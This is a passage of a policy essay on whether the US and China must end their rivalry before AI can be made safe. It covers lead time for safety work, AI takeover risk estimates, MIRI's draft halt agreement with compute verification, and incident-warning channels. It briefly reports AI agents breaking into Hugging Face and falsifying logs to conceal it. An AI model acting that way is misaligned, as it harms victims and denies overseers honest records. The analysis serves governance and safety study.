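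If the leading side slows down until its rival catches up, the extra time it gains for safety equals its lead, however much it slows. If American developers with a 6.5-month lead slow to half speed while Chinese developers carry on as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 13 months. In that time the Americans make 6.5 months' worth of progress, so they gain 6.5 extra months for safety. If they slow only to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 26 months, but the extra time is still 6.5 months.

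80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* finds that the best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did 6.5 months earlier. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two". A 6.5-month lead would cover between about a quarter and a little over half of that time.

The real position may be better than the calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace with less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the Americans closely. If American companies slowed down, their followers would probably slow down somewhat too. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American developers' computing power or methods would use up some, but probably not all, of the lead, and that the United States might be able to regulate AI without a deal with China.

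In its other scenario, companies keep developing at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. A six-month delay would deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might not shrink. But delaying release does not prevent accidents that happen before it, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

### How much lead does a precaution cost?

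Precautions that use computing power may delay a developer only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety measures on the race is "too small to matter". It estimates that ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years. If each tenfold increase gives the same lead, a developer that uses a share x of its computing power for precautions loses log₁₀(1/(1 − x)) times 12 to 24 months.

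| Share of computing power given to safety | Time lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 to 3 days |
| 20% | 1.2 to 2.3 months |
| 50% | 3.6 to 7.2 months |

American companies could therefore give safety a fifth of their computing power, as OpenAI once promised, and keep most of a 6.5-month lead. Giving it half might use up the whole lead. The conversion from computing power to months is rough, though. Chinese developers have about a sixteenth of America's computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, which by the same formula would put them 14 to 29 months behind rather than 6.5. Copying and more efficient use of chips must explain part of the difference.

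The formula doesn't cover precautions that rule out a whole way of working. Amodei thinks AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026, and that companies should pursue this "very carefully, if at all". Suppose developers that automate their research move twice as fast as those that don't. A developer that gave up automation while a rival used it would then lose a month of its lead every month, so a 6.5-month lead would be gone in 6.5 months. Giving up automation may be the most important precaution, and it is the hardest to sustain with a lead.

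### Greenblatt's plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, describes how much time for safety work different levels of political support might provide.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead and uses it | 1 to 3 years |
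| C | The leading company, which uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt puts the risk that AI takes over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The forum post *The current bottleneck is political will* gives his figure for Plan D, which is roughly the present situation, as about 45%. The post stresses that moving from D to A would remove about 84% of the remaining risk, and argues that political will is scarcer than research. But moving from E to D removes 30 percentage points of risk, compared with 38 for moving from D to A. On these figures, having a few determined people in each company reduces the risk by nearly as much as adding an international agreement would. Greenblatt recommends concentrating mainly on Plans C and D.

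These numbers are one researcher's tentative guesses, and they don't isolate the effect of cooperation because each plan combines more time with more effort. He puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 55% under Plan D and 93% under Plan A, which suggests he would consider an agreement extremely valuable but not a prerequisite. Plan A also requires an agreement about AI rather than an end to the rivalry.

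America's 6.5-month lead over China would fit within Plan C, but that plan depends on one company's lead over its nearest competitor, which may also be American. If the company slowed down by the full 6.5 months to be cautious, it could lose to another American company.

### What could happen to the lead

A lead in AI helps with alignment only if the country ahead is willing to use it to slow down. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours reports. On that view, a short lead is a reason to hurry. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, doubts that a longer lead would change minds. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She notes that Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year, while commentators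 have kept describing China as catching up. If she is right, political decisions depend on how long officials think the lead is, and they may never think it is long enough.

The government's current position supports her argument. Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The companies were more receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support, and that OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators too. But without government backing, the second step remains legally risky, and each company still has reason to use the lead to move faster. Qian points out that people who want a longer lead also propose pushing American AI forward, including by having AI improve itself. That would leave more time for caution, but it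 would involve the kind of development Amodei most wants to be cautious about.

China could also steal the lead. Copying techniques takes months, but spies who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could close the gap in a day. The stolen model would keep its alignment training, but China could retrain it to remove the safeguards. Amodei wants stricter controls on chips, a crackdown on smuggling and measures against unauthorised distillation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes the obstacles. China can rent the best American chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, and it can retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earths that American missiles and drones need. It has also avoided buying some chips that Washington was willing to sell, to develop its own industry.

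Pursuing a lead may also provoke the rival. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control AI that powerful. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Beijing can see containment in a plan that Americans consider cautious, which makes the plan's third step harder.

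In 2024, the physicist Max Tegmark objected that Amodei's alliance would be a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either builds AI that nobody can control. His objection depends on alignment not being ready in time. It would be much weaker if the leading side used its advantage to solve alignment.

The danger of provocation would remain even then. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the name "AGI realism" (AGI means artificial general intelligence) for the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead and that it must not botch the job. Katzke and Futerman argue that this kind of reasoning undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a rival has a strong reason to stop the leader from building it, perhaps by sabotage or war. A modest lead held for safety is less threatening than a bid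 for dominance, but a rival may not be able to tell them apart.

### Could aligned systems still bring disaster?

In March 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* that competition could end in catastrophe even if the leaders align their systems. In one of his stories, companies gradually automate their management. The most automated firms outcompete the rest, so others follow, and the firms increasingly trade with one another too fast for anyone to supervise. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water. Replacing any one firm wouldn't help, because another would take over its role.

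One reader replied that the systems in this story are misaligned in the ordinary sense because they don't serve their owners' goals. If they did, they would presumably tell their owners that the water was running out.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on RLHF, thought that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmological time. If so, that weakens an argument Critch might make, that anyone who spends money on human needs will lose to competitors who reinvest everything.

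Whether Christiano is right depends on how the cost grows. Suppose two AI-run businesses grow by 30% a year, and one also pays a fixed annual bill for human needs, equal to 1% of its starting wealth. The bill soon becomes trivial relative to its wealth, and the business ends up only about 3% smaller than its rival. If it instead gave up 1% of its current wealth every year, it would be about 40% smaller after 50 years and more than 99% smaller after 500. Food and housing for a stable population are more like the fixed bill, which supports his view.

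Critch agreed that the loss would be small, but he didn't think this meant humanity was on course to survive. If it was, he thought progress on bargaining, cooperation and governance would deserve most of the credit, rather than progress on alignment. He said he wasn't telling anyone to stop working on alignment. They also agreed that competition would most obviously do harm through insecure property rights or a race into space.

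A court can protect a company that is 3% smaller than its rival, but a state that falls behind may fear invasion. Christiano's reassurance is therefore weakest for rival governments. The number of rivals matters too. Discussion with readers of the forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* led its writer to think humanity could survive several superintelligences under human control if only a few governments held them.

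### Casper and Byrnes

In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, Stephen Casper (2025) argues that alignment is enough for safety only if the wider effects of many systems together cannot cause a catastrophe, as they do in Critch's story, and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. Casper doubts that either condition will hold. He expects that powerful AI will spread beyond one group, so some of its owners will be reckless or malicious.

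Casper compares AI to nuclear technology. Reactors reliably produce power and bombs reliably destroy cities, so in his terms the "nuclear alignment" problem is almost solved. The world is still in danger because of the institutions that control the weapons. He adds that progress in alignment can bring powerful AI sooner and make it more useful to people who mean harm. He wants the field to put more effort into government expertise, transparency and preparation for disasters.

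Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, answered in the comments that hardly anyone in the field thinks alignment is sufficient. He thinks it is necessary, and so is getting people to use it. He compared alignment methods to BSL-4 laboratories, the strictest grade of biological laboratory. Some scientists still study dangerous viruses in less secure laboratories, but that doesn't make the secure ones a waste of effort. He argued that one group should invent the precautions and make them cheap, while others campaign for their use.

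Casper replied that he didn't oppose having alignment solutions, but thought the leading companies gave them too much attention. The two differ mainly over how hard the technical problem is. Casper thought existing alignment methods were more likely than not already good enough, while Byrnes expected future systems to be much harder to align. OpenAI's trouble with its agents in 2026 supports Byrnes's view. Casper's expectation that powerful AI will spread has held up better, since Chinese developers are only months behind.

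Another commenter objected that AI far more capable than people would help solve coordination problems, so today's institutions may matter for only a few decades. That could happen if the systems served everyone's interests. Systems loyal to rival governments might instead help each side outmanoeuvre the other.

Casper's argument gives only limited support to the view that peace must come first, because a country can build most of the institutions he wants on its own. The United States could train more inspectors or require companies to disclose accidents without any change in its relations with China.

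### What one side can do alone

Some parts of the problem are separable from geopolitics because one side could complete them without its rival's help. One is finding an alignment method, provided there is enough time. Another is producing evidence that a type of system is dangerous, which could persuade both governments at once. A country can also regulate its own companies, and it can delay its own systems by up to roughly the length of its lead.

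Longer delays are not workable for one side alone, and neither is giving up automated AI research while a rival continues with it. One side also cannot ensure that no developer anywhere builds a badly aligned superintelligence, unless well-aligned systems could contain one. Alignment also cannot determine how governments use obedient systems against each other.

Whether a country can take a precaution alone depends heavily on how long the precaution takes. One that takes two years is far longer than America's current lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. If researchers found a way to do the same job in three months, the United States could do it alone.

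## How much agreement between the United States and China is needed, and how much exists?

The United States and China could reduce some of the danger from AI through agreements that need almost no trust, such as a promise to warn each other when a system gets out of control. Stopping both countries from building superintelligence would take much more, including inspectors in each other's data centres. By late November 2026 the two governments had promised to warn each other and hold talks, and according to American officials their presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government had agreed to slow AI development.

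The table orders the possible agreements by how much trust they need, starting with the least.

| Agreement | Danger it reduces | What each side needs to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | One side mistakes an accident for an attack | Very little, since a victim can examine its own systems |
| Shared testing practice | A developer overlooks a dangerous ability | Nothing to use a test, but access to the other side's models to know that it uses the test too |
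| Common limits on dangerous systems | A particular disaster, such as a machine starting a nuclear war | Nothing where each side wants the limit anyway, otherwise inspections |
| A verified halt | Someone builds a superintelligence that nobody can control | Chips, data centres and research |

### Warnings and tests

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the American broadcaster VOA that warnings would probably concern serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's AI agent did this in China, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the United States had attacked them.

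A phone call from Washington would help only if Beijing had reason to believe it. Suppose Chinese officials think one such incident in five is a deliberate attack, and that an attacker would call and claim an accident half the time. If the United States reported every real accident, a call would lower their estimate of the chance that the incident was an attack from 20% to about 11%. If it reported only half of them, the estimate would stay at 20%, because a call would be equally likely after an attack or an accident.

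The value of the channel therefore depends on what companies tell their own governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Companies may also be unaware of some incidents. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

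Warnings only reduce the chance that an accident leads to war, while shared testing might make the accident itself less likely. If Chinese researchers found a reliable way to tell whether an agent would escape from a restricted environment, American companies could try it on their own models without having to trust anyone. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that a rival could also learn from some tests how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

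It's harder to know whether the other side runs the tests, especially for China. Americans can download most of the best Chinese models and test them themselves, but American companies mostly don't release their best models for download, so China would have to rely on whatever access those companies gave it.

### Limits that each side wants anyway

Some limits need no inspection. No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its own, so each government has reason to keep humans in charge of its own nuclear weapons whatever the other does. A joint promise adds some reassurance and makes it more embarrassing to change the policy later.

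Such a promise covers only part of the danger, though. A president could keep sole control over nuclear weapons and still launch them because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles. Human involvement can also become a formality. An officer who receives 100 recommended targets an hour has 36 seconds for each. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

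Limits on what developers may build are much harder to agree on without inspections. If both governments banned AI systems from designing their successors without close human supervision, each might suspect the other of secretly allowing it, and a government that cheated could gain a large advantage. This sort of limit would also give alignment researchers the most extra time.

### MIRI's draft agreement

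In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published one of the most demanding proposals. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until it could proceed safely. People could keep using existing AI.

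The draft measures training runs by the total number of calculations they use.

| Calculations in a training run | Rule | A past model of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Allowed | Many small research models |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if declared and monitored | GPT-3 (2020), about 3 × 10²³ |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | DeepSeek-V3 (2024), about 3 × 10²⁴; GPT-4 (2023), estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ |

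A lower limit of 10²³ applies to further training of an existing model. These limits would have ruled out models that are already years old, which leaves a margin in case developers learn to train more capable models with less computation.

States would also have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip released in 2022) and keep it in a declared facility. An H100 in practice manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so the largest unregistered group would need about five years to reach the banned size. Reaching it in three months would take about 320 H100s.

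Such a small number of chips would draw less than half a megawatt, and a satellite would probably miss them. Inspectors would therefore have to track chips from the factory, which is made more practical by the fact that only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But China is developing its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to Nvidia's suppliers.

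Inspectors also have to know what the registered chips are doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way to check. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is training. Inspectors collect records from a random sample of chips, and the developer must hand over the history of the training that produced them. The inspectors then repeat short stretches of that training to see whether they get the same result. If a developer used 1% of its chips for a banned run, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The method works only if nobody can tamper with the chips, and it can't detect unregistered chips.

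### Objections to the draft

Unregistered chips are a serious problem. Suppose the world holds ten million chips as powerful as an H100 and one in a thousand is unregistered. Those 10,000 chips could repeat GPT-4's training in about two months. Whoever had them would still need to gather them in one place and keep hundreds of people quiet, so informers and spies, both of which MIRI relies on, might find what inspectors had missed.

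Training methods also improve. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to get the same result falls by roughly two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run just under the limit would, after two years, match one that had earlier used nine times as much computing. MIRI proposes banning the research that produces such improvements, as well as research that would make cheating harder to detect. This may be the weakest part of the plan, because ideas are harder to track than chips, and enforcing the ban would mean monitoring scientists in both countries for years.

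If a state seems about to build a superintelligence and diplomacy fails, the draft allows members to enforce the agreement through "protective actions", which could extend to destroying the state's hardware. This threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against China or the United States could start the war that the agreement was partly meant to prevent, and each might doubt that the other would attack.

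MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist, though Congress has shown a few signs of it. According to VOA, Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called in November 2026 for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But the president opposes any such measure.

Only some of these objections depend on the rivalry. Better training methods would weaken the limit even if the United States and China were allies, because some company or smaller state could still use them. Hidden chips and military enforcement are much more dangerous between enemies. MIRI built the plan around verification because it expected the parties to distrust each other, so even this proposal doesn't require them to end their rivalry first. But each government would have to let foreign inspectors into facilities that its armed forces may also use. The Soviet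 Union refused similar inspections in 1946.

### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seems to have treated them mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. The Americans concentrated on national security and managing risk.

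That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. It adds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

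Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to resume intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House summit followed on 24 September.

Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the White House's list of results, which includes a short passage on AI. The passage describes a new dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", whose next exchange was to take place by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The passage does not commit either country to any limits.

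The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) has a different emphasis. In it, Xi tells Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. His reported remarks on AI don't mention the incident channel. The omission may mean little, since the ministry published its account a day before the White House released its own.

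In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare tests of advanced models and discuss how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working.

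Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", their name for a steadier relationship.

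It is less clear whether the AI dialogue held its promised exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested that the promise referred to the presidents' meeting. If so, the two governments kept it, but an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran can't have left much time for comparing tests. The Global Times and VOA accounts of the summit don't mention a separate session of officials.

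The understanding on military AI was the most specific result, but it is vague. The Straits Times reported that in his television interview the next day, Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, then said AI shouldn't act alone in "major" military actions. The first version would cover a ship's automatic missile defences, but the second probably wouldn't. VOA didn't find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how it would work.

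Of the items in the table, the two countries have promised warnings, plan to discuss testing, and have stated one limit that each probably wants anyway. They have not publicly defined an incident, so Triolo's threshold remains unsettled, and they have nothing resembling inspections.

### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

A halt would be easiest to agree on if China had little interest in superintelligence, and pointless to propose if China were determined to build it first. American officials often assume that China is determined to build it first. In June 2026 Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to South China Morning Post's *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Such statements show what American officials fear but aren't evidence of China's intentions.

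The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's State Council issued in August 2025, sets targets for spreading AI through industry, science and public services. It aims for adoption of intelligent devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets with systems far short of superintelligence.

China's reluctance to buy the American chips it is allowed to buy, while it builds its own supply, also suggests that its leaders don't expect the first superintelligence to decide everything within two or three years. If they did, they would presumably buy every chip they could get. Their choice makes more sense if they expect a long contest in which depending on American suppliers is the greater danger. They may also doubt that Washington would keep selling.

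Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a beginning and the final goal was superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on computing and AI. But Alibaba sells computing power, so Wu has commercial reasons to talk this way, as his American counterparts do. His remark also doesn't show that the Chinese government shares his goal.

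Chinese developers also publish most of their best models for anyone to download, which they would be unlikely to do if they were seeking a decisive military advantage. But China's armed forces want AI that lets them decide faster than an enemy, according to Liao. The government could also be running a secret project. Such a project would struggle to take the lead with about a sixteenth of America's computing power, though a breakthrough in method might change that.

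On this evidence, China is trying hard to stay close behind the United States, but its government isn't visibly rushing to build superintelligence. At the White House, Xi described economic competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, rather than one with winners and losers, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. Beijing might therefore give up less than Americans suppose by accepting a limit on superintelligence. The limit would still look like containment if it kept China in second place, so Chinese leaders would probably want something in return, such as access to chips. They might also start to race if American companies seemed close to building a superintelligence.

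### A framework that could survive rivalry

The Chinese security scholar Liu Chong proposes a minimum framework for AI that would hold while the United States and China go on competing. His proposal contradicts the view that the rivalry must end first. If he is right, the test of an agreement is whether each side would still want to keep it after the next quarrel over Taiwan or chips.

An incident channel should pass that test, because a government most needs to explain its accidents when its rival is already suspicious, but the record of similar channels is mixed. The American and Chinese navies have met since 1998 to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. In August 2022 China cancelled the meetings because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and China's defence minister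 declined a call from his American counterpart. The naval talks resumed in April 2024, and officials met again in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

China broke off contact when tension rose and contact would have been most useful, then restored it without any settlement over Taiwan. This supports a weaker form of Liu's position, that agreements can outlast a crisis between rivals but may not work during one. A channel staffed by engineers, which either side could use without a political decision, might work better than one that depends on ministers taking calls. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes.

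The current arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ...". What happened to the Geneva channel suggests that personal ties are an unreliable basis for cooperation. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changes in American politics to test the relationship.

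### How much further could they go?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the limit of what relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to restrict itself. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

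American policy supports his pessimism. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bessent had said in May that he didn't think the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected to write American practices and values into the rules and then take them to the rest of the world. A Chinese official who read that might conclude that China should catch up before signing anything.

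Beijing talks more warmly about cooperation, but it hasn't offered to slow down either. Chinese companies could heed Xi's call for human control and still build more capable systems as fast as they can.

The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. She points out that the heads of four leading AI companies all say the technology is dangerous, and asks what stops them from agreeing to pause together and then persuading China's leader. She is right that nobody has tried very hard. But when Amodei proposed slowing down five months later, the other three executives she names supported him, and they still faced legal risk and a president who rejected the idea. McGuire's limit therefore depends partly on what these governments currently want, and one of them could change it by deciding that an uncontrolled superintelligence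 would be worse than neither country winning.

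## Could the rivalry be ended before advanced AI arrives?

The United States and China probably can't end their rivalry first if advanced AI arrives within the next few years. Rivals have occasionally become friends in under a decade, but only after one of them had a pressing reason to give way, and nobody can control when such a reason will arise. Anyone who wants peace first would therefore have to delay AI, which neither country can do for long without the other's agreement. Peace may also depend on how AI is developed, because a race for advanced AI could itself start a war.

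### How long rivalries last

Most rivalries between states are brief. Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, count 1,166 of them since 1816 and class only 63, about one in 18, as enduring. The rivalry between the United States and China looks much more like the enduring ones. The two countries fought each other in Korea and have had repeated crises over Taiwan.

Enduring rivalries last for decades partly by definition, since Diehl and Goertz require at least six military disputes over at least 20 years. Other researchers use different definitions, and their lists range from 34 to 290 rivalries. So we can't reliably predict from these data how long the current rivalry will last, and how past rivalries ended is more informative than their average length.

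*How Enemies Become Friends* (Kupchan, 2010) examines 20 cases in which states tried to leave rivalry behind. It counts a case as a success only if the states scrap their war plans and both leaders and public come to see war between them as almost unthinkable. Half of the cases are failures. The odds for a typical rivalry are worse, because Kupchan picked cases in which reconciliation had at least begun.

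His main example of a successful reconciliation is Britain and the United States, which had fought two wars and come close to several more. In 1895 they quarrelled over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. The Admiralty told the cabinet that it lacked the ships for a war with America because Britain had too many other enemies to watch, and Britain accepted arbitration. The Americans were surprised and began making concessions too. The two governments started with fishing rights and distant borders and left the hardest questions for later. *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere Anglo-American relations, 1895-1905* dates the friendship from the settlement of two of those questions, through a 1901 treaty that let the Americans build a canal across Central America and a 1903 agreement on Alaska's border. By about 1904 Britain was discarding its plans for war with the United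 States. The reconciliation had taken around eight years, after more than a century of hostility.

The Cold War ended very differently, with the collapse of the Soviet Union. The United States and the Soviet Union had avoided fighting each other for over forty years, but Kupchan doesn't count those years as a stable peace because both kept war plans ready throughout. Three decades after the collapse, Russia and the United States were hostile again.

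Kupchan leaves France and Germany, the usual example of enemies who became friends, out of his cases because their friendship followed defeat and occupation. That path is a poor model for nuclear powers.

### Would the United States and China qualify?

Kupchan argues that reconciliation begins when a state facing more threats than it can handle makes the first move. Neither the United States nor China seems to be in that position. He also finds that reconciliation is easier between countries with similar social orders and some common culture. Britain and the United States had these, but the United States and China mostly don't.

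Some of Kupchan's findings are more encouraging. Autocracies can make peace, as Brazil and Argentina did when they began to settle their differences in 1979 under military governments. In a talk about his book, Kupchan said that trade hadn't caused reconciliation in the cases he studied, and that diplomacy had to settle the political grievances first. If he is right, the trade truce between Trump and Xi matters less for lasting peace than what they do about Taiwan.

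Domestic politics may be harder than the diplomacy. The British cabinet hid the navy's withdrawal from the western Atlantic because it expected an outcry. Most of the failures in Kupchan's study happened because groups inside one country felt threatened by the new friendship and blocked it. Success can also be temporary. China and the Soviet Union were partners in the early 1950s and bitter enemies a decade later, after a quarrel that began over ideology.

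### How soon might advanced AI arrive?

Forecasts made in 2026 put advanced AI anywhere from about two years to more than twenty years away, partly because forecasters were predicting different things. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave his odds in May, The Decoder reported. Metaculus has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters in April and May.

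| Forecaster | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% likely by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system that passes a few set tests, including a school exam and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AI that beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
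| Experts | The same | 2050 |

Clark's company sells AI and benefits if people expect rapid progress. The institute's dates may instead be too late, since it has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its dates also assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely. None of these definitions identifies when AI becomes dangerous, which is the date that matters for the argument about peace. An AI that could improve itself might be dangerous years before it could outperform the best accountants.

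If the United States and China began to reconcile today and moved as fast as Britain and the United States once did, they would finish in about 2034. That is after the dates in the first three rows of the table and well before those in the last two.

They may not begin today, though. Suppose a rivalry like this one has a one-in-40 chance of ending in any given year, a rate chosen only for illustration. The chance that it ends would be about 5% by the close of 2028, 14% by October 2032, and about 45% by 2050. So even on the slowest forecast in the table, the rivalry would be slightly more likely than not to still be going when advanced AI arrives.

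### Peace first means delaying AI

Suppose dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in 2032 and the rivalry will end in 2050. Ending the rivalry first would then require delaying AI by 18 years. America's lead would allow about half a year of that delay. The rest would require something like the verified halt that MIRI proposes, and two governments that still regard each other as enemies would have to agree to it and keep it.

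Under the strong version of the slogan, rivals can't cooperate on AI until they have made peace, so they also can't agree to the delay that would give them time to make it. If they can agree to an 18-year halt with inspectors in each other's data centres, then they can cooperate on AI while still rivals, and the strong version is false.

The states Kupchan studied became friends by exchanging small concessions, so an agreement on AI might be an early step in a reconciliation as well as a substitute for one. A channel for communicating about AI incidents is the kind of minor business that Britain and the United States started with. A limit on superintelligence is more like the canal, a matter of core security that they took up only after several years of smaller deals. If the shorter forecasts for advanced AI are right, Washington and Beijing would have to take up such a limit almost at once.

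### Is preventing war a good use of effort?

Even if peace can't come first, someone might still do more good by working for it. Stephen Clare, who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of great-power war, guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. But he counts five dangers that peace would reduce at once: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. Dividing the tenfold difficulty by the five dangers gives two, which is roughly why he advises people to work on a specific risk unless they would be two or three times more effective at preventing war.

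He is pessimistic partly because the field is crowded. He assumes that the American government employs 250,000 people on related matters and that 5% of their effort goes to the problems he cares about, the equivalent of 12,500 people. Adding 5% of the effort of another 10,000 people in universities and think tanks makes about 13,000. His organisation had earlier estimated that only about 400 people worked on existential risks from AI.

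Both judgements are very rough. Clare says he "could easily be wrong" about his calculation, and the two 5% figures are assumptions. If the true share were 1%, the total would be 2,600. He also thinks counting other countries could double or triple the 13,000. The figure of 400 is several years old, and many more people work on AI safety now.

Ord's estimates give a rather different answer from Clare's. Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at 10 percentage points, the risk from nuclear war at 0.1, and the total risk that would disappear without great-power war at about 1.7. Suppose some amount of work would cut a specific risk by 1% of its size, and the same amount of work would cut the chance of great-power war by only a tenth as much.

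| Work spent on | What it cuts | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1% of 10 points | 0.1 points |
| Great-power war | 0.1% of 1.7 points | 0.0017 points |
| Nuclear weapons | 1% of 0.1 points | 0.001 points |

On these figures, working for peace does more good than working directly on nuclear risk, because peace also reduces other dangers. But work on AI removes almost sixty times as much risk as work for peace. The gap is much wider than Clare's factor of two because his shortcut treats the five dangers as equally large and assumes that peace would shrink all of them in proportion. In Ord's estimates, AI is by far the largest danger, and most of the risk from it would remain in a peaceful world.

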